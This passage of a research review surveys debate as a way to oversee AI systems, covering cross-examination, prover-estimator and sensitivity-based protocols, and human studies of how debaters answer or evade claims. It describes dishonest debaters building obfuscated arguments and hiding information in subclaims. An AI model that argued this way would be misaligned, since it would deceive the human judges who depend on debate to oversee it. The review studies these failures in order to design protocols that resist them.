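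The remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice as she was just after making her claims, before she knew which of them he would contest. He asks the copy whether "up to the fifth" includes the fifth entry, and can quote the answer to the judge. If the copy says it does, he contests the 19, and if not, the 21. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues designed approximations, including a game between two teams of two. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, in which the full argument can be exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination also seemed to help in practice.

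Debaters who hedged honestly could also lose to overconfident opponents. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's number looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, solved this by scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities and training them to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

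### When neither debater can find the error

Even with these rules, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

RSA-2048 is a number so large that nobody can factor it with known methods, although a quick test shows that it isn't prime. Alice claims that it is prime, and splits this into the claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these is false. He would need to know where a factor lies to choose a false one to contest, and if he could keep choosing correctly, he could factor the number.

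Bob can tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but Alice can say the same about his proof that the test works. Long honest arguments lose if the judge accepts such complaints, while long dishonest ones win if the judge requires debaters to point to the mistake. Checking a few random steps hardly helps, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a debate, because Bob might convince the judge that a flaw in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so that Alice's failure to find a flaw counts in his favour. They found no such difference in their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied.

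Their recipe starts from the answer the debater has to defend. The debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. They argue for this claim, then look for another to support it. After many repetitions, they either are defending something true or have collected enough useful false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

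The judge can't dismiss an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are often long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up an honest argument that had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. At the final claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by a few percentage points at most, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge.

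They concluded that if we can't rely on debaters to find flaws, we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't make its conclusion wrong. Later protocols build on both possibilities.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided obfuscation by giving up recursion. One debater writes out every step of an argument that a person could check, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win, because each step can be checked. Alice couldn't use her argument about RSA-2048 under these rules, because she would have to write out an impossibly long list of divisions.

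This burden also falls on honest debaters. A programmer defending a large change to software would have to document how and why every piece of it works, and answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version of an argument that people can judge may be too long to produce even if the AI system's own reasoning is short. Although the human needs to check only one step, the method works only for questions whose full argument the debaters are able to write.

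### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) kept recursion but changed who picks the disputed claim. Alice, the prover, splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true and how their errors are correlated. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she gets the direction right and loses points if she doesn't. Each round checks Bob's new probabilities against his previous ones, and the last round checks them against human judgment.

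Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose he and Alice both know that one of eight reported ledger entries is wrong, but not which one. Bob says that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally suspect, so each has a 7/8 chance of being right. If Alice picks an entry and says 7/8 is too low, she gains 1/8 of a point if the entry is right and loses 7/8 of a point if it is wrong. The entry is right seven times out of eight, so on average she gains nothing.

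If Alice knew which entry was wrong, she could pick another and gain 1/8 every time. The proof prevents this by giving Bob somewhat more computing power than Alice, including the ability to consult her strategy. He can then find probabilities that she can't tell apart from the true ones.

But Bob can also use this tactic against an honest Alice. If all eight entries are right, he can still claim that one is wrong and give each entry a 1/8 chance of being the wrong one. Because the total depends on every entry, this lets him reject a true total, while Alice can only show that he was off by 1/8 on any one entry.

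The protocol therefore needs arguments that are stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. To define this, start with the correct answers to the subclaims and change some of them at random, so that each is wrong with probability at most ε. The changes may be linked, as in "exactly one is wrong". The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such way of changing the answers,

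P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In the ledger, making one random entry wrong gives ε = 1/8 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 8. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies can be more stable. If two-thirds of the studies support a drug, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

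The valid arguments in Betz's model establish their conclusions only if every premise is true, so ρ is the number of premises. A long proof can therefore be a poor argument in this kind of debate, even though it can force an opponent to change position.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can secure a positive average payoff against any Bob if she can split the question in a stable way and answer every subclaim. They also proved that, whatever strategy Alice chooses, some Bob can limit her average payoff according to how often her answers are right. This guarantee doesn't require stability, so Alice can't win by obfuscating. But she also loses with true arguments that she can split only in an unstable way. For mathematical claims, they suggest having software check the proofs instead.

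The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It constructs his probabilities with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds those probabilities another way. The second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and only for a Bob who can adapt after Alice has fixed her strategy. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

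An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given above.

### Drawing the disputed claim at random

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one. At the end, a person checks the last claim drawn.

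Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If only a minority really do, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by checking a claim at random. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single false claim could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can instead object that her argument is too sensitive. This objection is purely to the argument's form, and it succeeds even if everything Alice has said is true.

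Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. If Alice's answer is wrong, a debate of d rounds exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, that is 1 in 16, so 47 separate debates would catch her at least 95% of the time. Checking everything could require going through 99 × 99 = 9,801 claims. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of splitting the question, she never loses, so a single loss is enough to expose a false answer.

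These guarantees hold for each question separately, not just on average, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also showed that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without seeing how people reach them. When every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, reliably telling a true conclusion from a false one takes a number of verdicts proportional to ρ^d, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument in advance. Doing better would require a further assumption about how human judgment works.

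### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect in the question and transcript combined.

In their main construction, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation and Bob points to one that is wrong. They call this cross-examination too, although nobody questions a copy of Alice. If there are s steps, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to identify the step Bob means and three more for its two inputs and its result, which comes to 23 bits for about a million steps. They proved that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can settle essentially every problem in PSPACE. If the answer depends on all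 n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves at most about three bits.

The total is this low because the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step. When he can't, the lower bound of Li and colleagues applies, which for ρ = 4 and ten rounds is 4¹⁰, or about a million human verdicts. It is an open question whether a small number of bits can be enough when the debaters' computing power is limited.

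Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. The judge in this model compares a step with a fixed table of logic, but judges in the physics debates might have had to read earlier rounds just to understand what the final claim meant.

### Learning when nobody reveals the right answer

The honest side of a debate can have a winning strategy that the debaters never discover. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who start out without knowing how the judge decides. Questions arrive one at a time, each with a right answer of 0 or 1. A Proposer answers, argues for that answer against a Responder, and receives a verdict from a verifier, which represents the human judge. The debaters know which verifiers are possible but not which one they face, and nobody tells them the right answers.

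A mistake is a question that the Proposer answers incorrectly. The debaters count as learning if their total mistakes stay below a fixed limit, however many questions arrive. Learning here doesn't mean becoming more persuasive, and the theory doesn't model neural network training.

The Responder's goal strongly affects how many mistakes the pair make. Suppose the Responder minimises the number of debates it loses in the worst case. That case is a Proposer that always has unbeatable arguments, so every strategy is equally good, including one that always helps the Proposer win. In one example, this lets the Proposer keep a wrong answer that nobody challenges, and the pair get at least a quarter of all questions wrong on average, even though the Proposer's expected losses are at most 1.5 debates. If the Responder instead minimises only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of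 mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

Another example shows that competing debaters with this better goal can still do worse than cooperating ones. It contains one question whose answer the debaters don't know and infinitely many others whose answer they know is 0. On each of the others, the Proposer has to pick one of two arguments without knowing which will work, and a good Responder wins half the time. If the unknown question comes up every time, the first verdict reveals its answer, so cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But a competitive Proposer could ignore the verdicts and guess afresh each time, getting half the answers wrong and losing half its debates. This still counts as an optimal strategy, because the Proposer loses no more debates than it would in the worst case anyway.

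A Proposer that remembered the first verdict would be just as optimal by that standard, so the example shows that competitive goals allow this failure but not that they cause it.

### What the proofs assume about human judges

The protocols for limited debaters represent human judgment as an oracle that gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to any question. The theorems prove that a debate can extend those answers to larger questions. They rely on the untested assumption that the answers are right and don't change with the wording or the order of the debate. Li and colleagues also assume that people can easily verify that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the larger claim.

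Small errors can matter because the protocols rely so heavily on a single check. Suppose the judge in the 47 debates about published papers errs independently in 2% of final checks. An honest Alice would then have a 61% chance of losing at least one debate, and a single loss would no longer prove that her answer was false. More debates and a higher threshold could compensate for random mistakes, but not for a mistake the judge makes every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input as a problem for future work, along with debaters who hide information in their subclaims.

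Lechner and colleagues calculated how wrong verdicts affect the number of mistakes debaters make while learning. They assumed that the debaters cooperate and that the verifier gives up to k verdicts that are wrong by its own standard. If the debaters could learn from a perfect verifier with at most d mistakes, a randomised strategy keeps the expected number below 16kd. For some sets of verifiers, no strategy can avoid a number proportional to kd. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for every question, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. Debaters who learn only from verdicts may therefore never bring their error rate down to the judge's.

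## Transcripts: which claims get answered

In a recursive debate, debaters must contest one claim at a time, but in most debates people can answer whichever claims they like, and transcripts record which ones they answered. Much of the evidence comes from an online forum where people ask others to talk them out of a view, and from a series of public debates in the United States.

### What challengers attack and what changes minds

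ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies with a delta symbol (Δ), so the forum records reported changes of view as well as the arguments. *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2020) used posts and comments from January 2014 to September 2019 to study which sentences challengers attacked and which attacks succeeded.

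They counted a sentence as attacked if a direct reply to the post quoted it or contained a sentence that shared at least four words with it, leaving out common words such as "the". Some quoted sentences weren't attacked, but in the 500 comments they checked, commenters simply agreed with only 0.4% of the sentences they quoted. An attack counted as successful if the comment, or a later one in the thread below it, won a delta. Comments with more than three quotations couldn't count as successes, because some of the quoted sentences might have had nothing to do with the poster's change of mind.

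The main analysis covered 553,635 sentences from about 34,600 posts, each with at least one attacked sentence. Challengers attacked 159,417 of the sentences (29%) and succeeded with 11,464 of those (7%). They did not attack the rest, though some of those were only thanks to readers or notices of an edit.

Two of the researchers also read 156 attacks and sorted them by the challenger's reason. Challengers called the sentence false in only 12% of the attacks. Their most common reason, at 19%, was that the sentence was true but didn't support the poster's main claim. In another 18% they objected that it overlooked cases pointing the other way, and in 17% that it had exceptions. Challengers thus often accept a premise but reject the inference, which debaters in Betz's model cannot do.

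The next table compares the sentences that challengers attacked with those they attacked successfully. The odds of an attack are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high for sentences with the feature as for those without it. Ratios marked "n.s." are not significantly different from 1.

| Feature of the sentence | Odds ratio for being attacked | Odds ratio for success once attacked |
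|---|---|---|
| "Why" or "how" question | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| Negative sentiment | 1.34 | 1.00 (n.s.) |
| Hypothetical ("if", "unless") | 1.29 | 1.07 (n.s.) |
| Prediction | 1.22 | 1.02 (n.s.) |
| Definition | 1.04 (n.s.) | 1.32 |
| Poster says they are confused | 0.97 (n.s.) | 1.29 |
| Personal story | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Citation | 0.53 | 1.17 |
| Hedging, per standard deviation | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Subjective wording, per standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.97 |
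| Emotional intensity (arousal), per standard deviation | 1.02 | 0.95 |

Challengers tended to attack negative, subjective and emotionally intense sentences, but these were no easier to attack successfully, and sometimes slightly harder. They succeeded more often against sentences that contained citations, definitions, personal stories, signs of doubt, the word "data" or a percentage sign. Jo and colleagues suggest that people change their minds when someone undermines a fact they thought they had evidence for.

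Most of these differences are small. The ratio of 1.17 for success means a rise from a 7% success rate to about 8%. The ratios for subjective wording and emotional intensity are so close to 1 that they would hardly matter for a single sentence, and they are statistically significant mainly because the sample is so large. The difference for citations is larger. If 29% of sentences without a citation draw an attack, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 18% of sentences with one do.

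The success ratios also don't show that challengers should attack more citations, because they cover only sentences that somebody chose to attack. A person who attacks a citation has probably read the source or knows a better one, whereas anyone can object to an opinion. Less informed challengers might fail more often than they do now if they started attacking citations too. Jo and colleagues name the challenger's reputation and skill as confounders, and leave the causal question to later work.

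They compared sentences within the same broad subject, such as abortion or tax, but didn't adjust for how defensible each view was or how long each sentence was. A long sentence gives challengers more to object to, and is more likely to share four words with a reply by chance. The longest sentence in a post was attacked 43% of the time, compared with 36% for a randomly chosen one.

In the same data, content helped predict which sentences challengers would attack, but measures of tone did not. Jo and colleagues trained a statistical model to rank sentences by how likely challengers were to attack them, and scored it on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The full model scored 61.7. It scored 58.1 without information about topics and specific words and phrases, and 61.9 without the measures of tone. However, the content information included phrases such as "I believe" and "never",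 which also carry some tone.

### Answering the other side or changing the subject

On ChangeMyView, the person whose view is challenged decides whether the challenge worked, but in the Intelligence Squared debates, a public series in the United States, a live audience decides. Two teams of two or three experts argue for and against a motion. Each speaker gives a seven-minute opening statement, the teams question each other for about half an hour, and then each speaker gives a two-minute closing statement. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more percentage points wins.

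*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) measured how much each side took up the other's points in 108 debates. It identified the 20 words that most distinguished each team's opening statements from the other team's. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", these included "debt" and "boomer" for one side and "economy" and "volunteer" for the other. Once the discussion began, teams used their own words less and their opponents' words more, though they still used their own more than their opponents'. Winners moved away from their own words slightly more than losers did, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

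Winners and losers differed more clearly on points that came up only during the discussion, with winners taking up more of their opponents' new points (p < 0.01). Zhang and colleagues defined these points as new words that one side introduced and the other side used at least twice, about ten per debate. In the debate about millennials, one team called them "digital natives", and the winning team replied that members of Generation X had founded the companies that made them so.

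A team can also repeat an opponent's word while agreeing with the point, so three annotators read 50 of these points in context. They found 13 invalid, about a quarter, which had been wrongly coded as engagement, often because the two sides had used the same word for different ideas. Of the 37 valid points, the other side challenged 26 and supported 7, and 4 were unclear. Zhang and colleagues report that 78% of valid points were challenged, but this seems to leave out the unclear cases, and including them lowers the figure to 70%.

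These measures of which points each team took up predicted the winner in 63% of debates, compared with 50% for guessing. This modest link does not prove that answering opponents wins votes. A team that knows the subject better can answer more points, and might have persuaded the audience anyway. Losing teams may also have made weaker points, which are more tempting to answer.

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, analysed 118 debates from the same series, including nearly all of those discussed above. They assumed that some topics favour one side however well anyone argues. In a debate about the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people helps the side arguing for abolition. Their statistical model rated each topic as strong or weak for each side. When winners changed the topic, they moved to one that was strong for them 61.4% of the time, compared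 with 53.6% for losers. The model correctly predicted the winner in 74% of debates, and a simpler model using only linguistic features did so in 66%.

The figures on topic shifts are partly circular. The model inferred which topics were strong while being trained to predict who won, so it would tend to rate the winning side's topics as stronger. A check with three human judges avoids this problem, because they didn't know the results. Among topics they found coherent, they rated 44.4% as strong for the eventual winners and 30.1% as strong for the losers. But the judges often disagreed (their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also read the debaters' own arguments, so a skilful team could have made an ordinary topic look strong.

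One study links winning to answering opponents and the other links it to steering the debate elsewhere, but a single reply can do both. In a debate about admitting 100,000 Syrian refugees to the United States, one speaker said that 8 out of 10 Syrians resettled by his organisation had found work within six months. The other side accepted the premise, granting that the organisation had resettled its 415 Syrians well, but disputed the inference, objecting that this did not show what would happen with larger numbers. It then brought in cost, which suited its own case, saying that resettling a family in the United States costs about 13 times as much as resettling it closer to home.

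### Claims that speakers only imply

Debaters often imply claims without stating them, so the words a reply shares with a speech are a poor guide to which claims it answers. IBM researchers faced this problem when they built Project Debater, a system that debated people live. To rebut a speech several minutes long, the system first had to work out which claims the speaker had made.

For *Towards Effective Rebuttal* (2019), Lavee, Orbach and colleagues collected 400 recorded speeches on 200 topics. They used software to find claims on each topic in news articles, then asked annotators which of those claims each speech contained. Across 4,882 pairs of a speech and a claim, the annotators found the claim in 34.7%, but only 5.6% were explicit mentions.

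One of the claims was that compulsory voting is undemocratic. A speaker can say explicitly that "it is undemocratic to force everyone to vote". Another can say that people have a right not to vote and that nobody should be penalised for using it. The second speaker never mentions democracy, but many listeners would hear the same claim. At first, annotators disagreed so much about such cases that Lavee and colleagues added a separate label for implicit mentions. Even then, agreement on whether a speech contained a claim at all was only 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

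For *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal*, Orbach, Bilu and colleagues (2019) tried preparing rebuttals in advance. Without seeing the test motions, an experienced debater wrote claims that come up in many debates, such as that a policy is good for the economy, and a rebuttal to each. After editing, the list had 55 claims. Annotators then checked 200 speeches for the claims that might be relevant to each, and found 41% of those claims, 7% stated explicitly and 34% implied. In 87% of the cases they examined, most annotators thought the prepared rebuttal was a plausible reply to the speech.

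A reply can therefore seem to address a claim even if its author never heard the speech. The list sometimes produced absurd replies. If a speaker said that goal-line technology in football would cause greater problems in the future, the prepared answer was that governments have obligations to their citizens in the present. But the replies fit often enough that an apt reply is weak evidence that a debater understood the opponent. Software that guessed a speech's claims only from how often they came up in other debates even identified them better than a language model that compared the claims with the speaker's sentences.

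Implicit replies can seriously inflate a count of ignored claims. If debaters' replies were as indirect as the claims in these speeches, a coder who recognised only explicit replies would miss 34 of every 41 and record the claims those replies answered as ignored. When Jo and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, they asked a student to mark the attacked sentences in 100 posts whose commenters hadn't quoted anything, but comparison with a researcher's marks showed that the student's were subjective. They went back to counting only quotations and shared words, so the sentences they labelled unattacked include some that challengers answered in their own words.

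Such errors can also create a false link between a claim's form and the response to it. A coder or a program can easily recognise a reply to "73 percent of millennials volunteered in 2012", because the reply will probably repeat the figure or the verb. A reply to "young people care about others" could take many forms, so it is easier to miss. Even if opponents answered both claims equally often, they would seem to ignore the vague one more.

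Speakers leave out premises as well as claims. Rosa's first argument in the kettle debate assumes that the shop counts the 14 days from the purchase. She never states this assumption, which turns out to be false, and Karl doesn't dispute it because his own count relies on it too. A premise like this is hard to spot because nobody has stated it, but a debater who notices it can overturn the whole argument.

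In *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) used 100 debate topics to compare ways of getting language models to attack premises that are both unstated and critical to the argument. Asking for the counterargument in one step consistently worked better than splitting the task into several, partly because invented content in an early step carried over into later ones. The best method was a one-step prompt that covered both stated and unstated premises. In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, Ku, Shin and colleagues had models debate each other to choose the unstated premise that best fits an argument. But a model that can attack an unstated premise when asked may not look for one in an ordinary debate.

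### Dropped arguments and limited time

In competitive debate, judges may treat a dropped argument as granted, much as Hamblin's rule commits listeners to statements they don't object to. This convention doesn't establish what the silent team believes. Separate experiments have tested how audiences react to silence.

Granting a dropped claim doesn't show that it matters, as with Rosa's forty earlier answers. A judge who just counts the points still standing at the end gives both teams a reason to make more points than their opponents have time to answer.

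Debaters with limited time have to decide which points to leave alone. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) say a debater can propose a new claim, reinforce an existing one, attack an opponent's claim, or rebut an opponent's attack. In the kettle debate, Rosa proposes the claim that the return is in time, and Karl attacks it with the leap year. She could have rebutted his attack by defending her original count, or reinforced her case by bringing up the forty earlier answers again.

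The paper introduces TreeDebater, a system that uses language models to plan these actions. During a debate, it records each claim in a tree, with the attacks on it as branches. Before the debate, it generates likely replies to its possible arguments, replies to those replies, and so on. It then scores each argument by looking k replies ahead:

f_k(x) = f_0(x) − γ · max f_{k−1}(y)

Here f_0(x) is how strong argument x looks on its own, and the maximum is over all replies y. The factor γ reduces the weight of the reply because the opponent may not make it. Suppose γ is 0.5. An argument that scores 0.8 on its own but whose best reply is worth 0.9 gets 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. An argument that scores 0.7 and whose best reply is worth 0.2 gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. TreeDebater would therefore rate the second argument higher, even though the first scores higher on its own.

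When the researchers compared rebuttal speeches, they found that human experts left some of their opponents' latest points unanswered. The experts reminded the audience of their own earlier claims and moved the debate back to those claims. TreeDebater did this too, whereas an earlier system, Agent4Debate, mostly attacked and rebutted the latest speech. When the researchers removed the tree that recorded the debate, TreeDebater lost track of earlier points and used a narrower range of actions.

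Listeners also seemed to prefer TreeDebater. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model, 46% of votes shifted towards its side and 13% towards Agent4Debate's. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 40% and 30%. But these results come from only four and seven motions, respectively, with three listeners per debate. They don't show that leaving points unanswered helped, because TreeDebater also prepared its arguments in advance and revised its speeches using feedback from a simulated audience.

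The four actions don't include conceding. If a speaker accepts a premise but denies that it supports the conclusion, as many challengers on ChangeMyView did, the scheme records only an attack. The scheme is therefore more useful for studying how debaters spend their time than for finding out which claims they accept.

### Repetition in debates between language models

Language models can also fill their turns by returning to old points. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, measured this in debates on 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated each motion in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, with eight turns per debate. Each model kept the same role in all six languages.

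Another model split every turn into separate arguments. Lai then used software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers to find the earlier argument in the debate closest to each new one. A turn's score is the average of these similarities, with a maximum of 1. Chinese debates scored about 0.05 higher than English ones with all three programs Lai tried. For the other four languages, whether the score was higher or lower than in English depended on the program.

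Much of the gap may come from how the software represents Chinese. With the main program, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009 when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and rescored them. A small difference remained after a further check for translation effects. Using human labels to calibrate the scores, Lai estimated that substantive repetition was about 5 percentage points more common in Chinese, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 8.9. An instruction to add something new in every turn lowered the scores in all six languages but didn't clearly narrow the gap.

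A debater who answers an opponent's claim can still get a high similarity score. "The kettle did not arrive on the 22nd" refutes "The kettle arrived on the 22nd", but the two sentences are very similar. Lai found both rebuttals and plain restatements among the most similar pairs, and the scores correlated only weakly (0.195) with people's labels of repetition. Zhang and colleagues treated a repeated word as a sign that a team had engaged with its opponents, while Lai treats a similar claim as a return to an earlier point. Either interpretation can be right, so someone has to read the exchange to tell which one is.

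## Experiments with human audiences: answered, unanswered and evaded points

A transcript can show that a debater left a claim unanswered, but not whether the audience noticed or cared. Experimenters can test this by including a reply for one audience and omitting it for another, or by playing the same answer after two different questions.

### Raising an objection and answering it

Lawyers disagree about whether pointing out the weak spots in their own case makes them more credible or just helps the other side. Persuasion researchers have tested this by comparing versions of the same message. A one-sided message omits the arguments against its conclusion, while a two-sided message mentions them and either refutes them or leaves them unanswered.

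In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 such comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the results as correlations, where 0 means that both versions were equally persuasive. Messages that refuted opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones (0.08, from 42 studies). Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones (−0.05, from 65 studies). If half of all readers ended up persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean the refuting message persuaded 54% of its readers and the one-sided message 46%.

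O'Keefe compared each kind of two-sided message only with one-sided messages, and the two sets of studies may have differed in their topics and audiences. *Testing a model of message sidedness* describes an experiment that compared all three versions using 17 messages. Refuting the opposing arguments worked best, leaving them out came second, and mentioning them without an answer came last. The effects were consistent across the messages, and the order matched that in an earlier meta-analysis by Jackson and Allen (1987).

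The order is less reliable for predicting how any one message will do. O'Keefe's 107 comparisons average almost exactly zero, and a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. Mixing the two kinds of two-sided message explains only some of that spread, because their averages are just 0.13 apart. A speaker who refutes an objection will therefore sometimes do worse than one who never mentions it.

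These studies also differ from a debate in who raises the objection. Suppose Rosa opens the kettle debate by mentioning that 6 March is the fifteenth day after the purchase. She can then explain why the count should start at delivery, or move on. If she left the point out of a one-sided message, the audience might never think of it. In the debate, Karl is about to bring it up, so she can't keep it from the judge. She can use the meta-analysis to decide whether to raise the objection first, but not to estimate how much it would hurt her case to leave Karl's version unanswered.

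O'Keefe also reviewed studies of how much a speaker should spell out. Messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion (a correlation of about 0.10, from 17 studies), laid out their supporting arguments more fully (0.14, from 18 studies) or named their sources (0.07, from 13 studies). Most of the named sources were good, so the last result may not hold for weak ones. On average, the benefits of a fuller argument outweighed the risk of giving listeners more to object to. Those benefits could be smaller in a debate, where a skilled opponent is looking for objections.

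### Replying to an opponent or staying silent

Two researchers at the University of Erfurt in Germany studied a situation closer to that of a debater whose opponent has already spoken. In six online experiments with 1,773 participants, people heard or read an interview with someone who rejected a scientific consensus. Five experiments were about vaccination and one about climate change. Participants rated their attitude and their intention to act (to get vaccinated, for example) before and after the discussion.

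In one version, a Mr Miller objects that a vaccine isn't 100% safe. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four continuations:

- Nobody replies to him.
- An advocate for the vaccine replies on the topic, with evidence that the vaccine is safe.
- The advocate replies to the technique, explaining that Miller has set an impossible standard because no medical product is completely safe.
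- The advocate does both.

The discussions made participants' attitudes and intentions less favourable overall, most of all when nobody replied. Compared with silence, having an advocate reduced the damage by 0.49 standard deviations for attitudes and 0.57 for intentions. Replying on the topic improved attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and intentions by 0.33, and replying to the technique improved both by 0.31. There was no evidence that doing both worked better than doing one. In the largest experiment, with 921 participants, the difference between one kind of reply and both was close to zero.

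The reply about technique explains what is wrong with Miller's demand for perfect safety, while the reply on the topic can ignore that demand and give reasons to trust the vaccine. Both helped by similar amounts, so the audience apparently didn't need to hear why the argument was bad, as long as someone gave a relevant answer.

The effect of silence is harder to interpret. When nobody replied, participants heard no one speak for the vaccine. None of the experiments included an advocate who talked about something else, as Karl did when Rosa mentioned the forty earlier answers. The large effect of silence could therefore come from the unanswered claim, the missing case for the vaccine, or both. By comparison, O'Keefe's speakers always made their own case, and his correlation of 0.08 is equivalent to only about 0.16 standard deviations.

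The researchers repeated the design with students and more varied samples, in German and English, as audio and as text. They registered their plans in advance for all but the first experiment. These repetitions make a chance result unlikely, but the same team ran them all and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. The team also couldn't explain why the replies worked. It tested whether they changed how persuasive the speakers seemed, how strong their arguments seemed, or how much participants knew about persuasion techniques, but none of these explained the effect.

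Replies did not backfire, even among people who had little confidence in vaccines. Those people and American conservatives seemed to benefit most, though the researchers treat the comparisons between groups as only suggestive. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020), which the same researchers wrote with a third colleague, proposes that journalists indicate how much evidence each side has. This is a different intervention from an opponent's reply, so the paper doesn't replicate the earlier work.

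### Answered claims keep some influence

In five of the six Erfurt experiments, the discussion usually left the audience less favourable than before, even when an advocate had replied. The researchers therefore thought it was better for an advocate to refuse to take part if that would cancel the event.

*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 comparisons with 6,878 participants, found the same pattern for misinformation in general. Corrections had a large effect, of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations after people saw the correction. This remaining effect was stronger in audiences that had come up with reasons to believe the misinformation.

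The exact sizes of these effects deserve little trust. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that nobody should take meta-analytic averages at face value, because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. This objection applies to O'Keefe's averages. It applies less to the Erfurt averages because they combine six experiments with nearly the same design, though any flaw in that design would affect all six.

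If a refuted claim keeps some of its influence, a debater can gain from making a false claim even when the opponent refutes it. In Irving and colleagues' game, the judge is supposed to count a refuted lie against the debater who told it, which an audience does not do if it merely believes the lie less than before.

### Answering a different question

Speakers can also avoid a question by answering another one. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested whether listeners notice. In four studies, people heard or watched a mock political debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. The moderator had asked him either about health care or about illegal drug use. Afterwards, listeners picked which of four questions he had been asked, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

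| Study | Participants | Recalled the question when he answered it | Recalled it when he dodged to a similar topic | Additional condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
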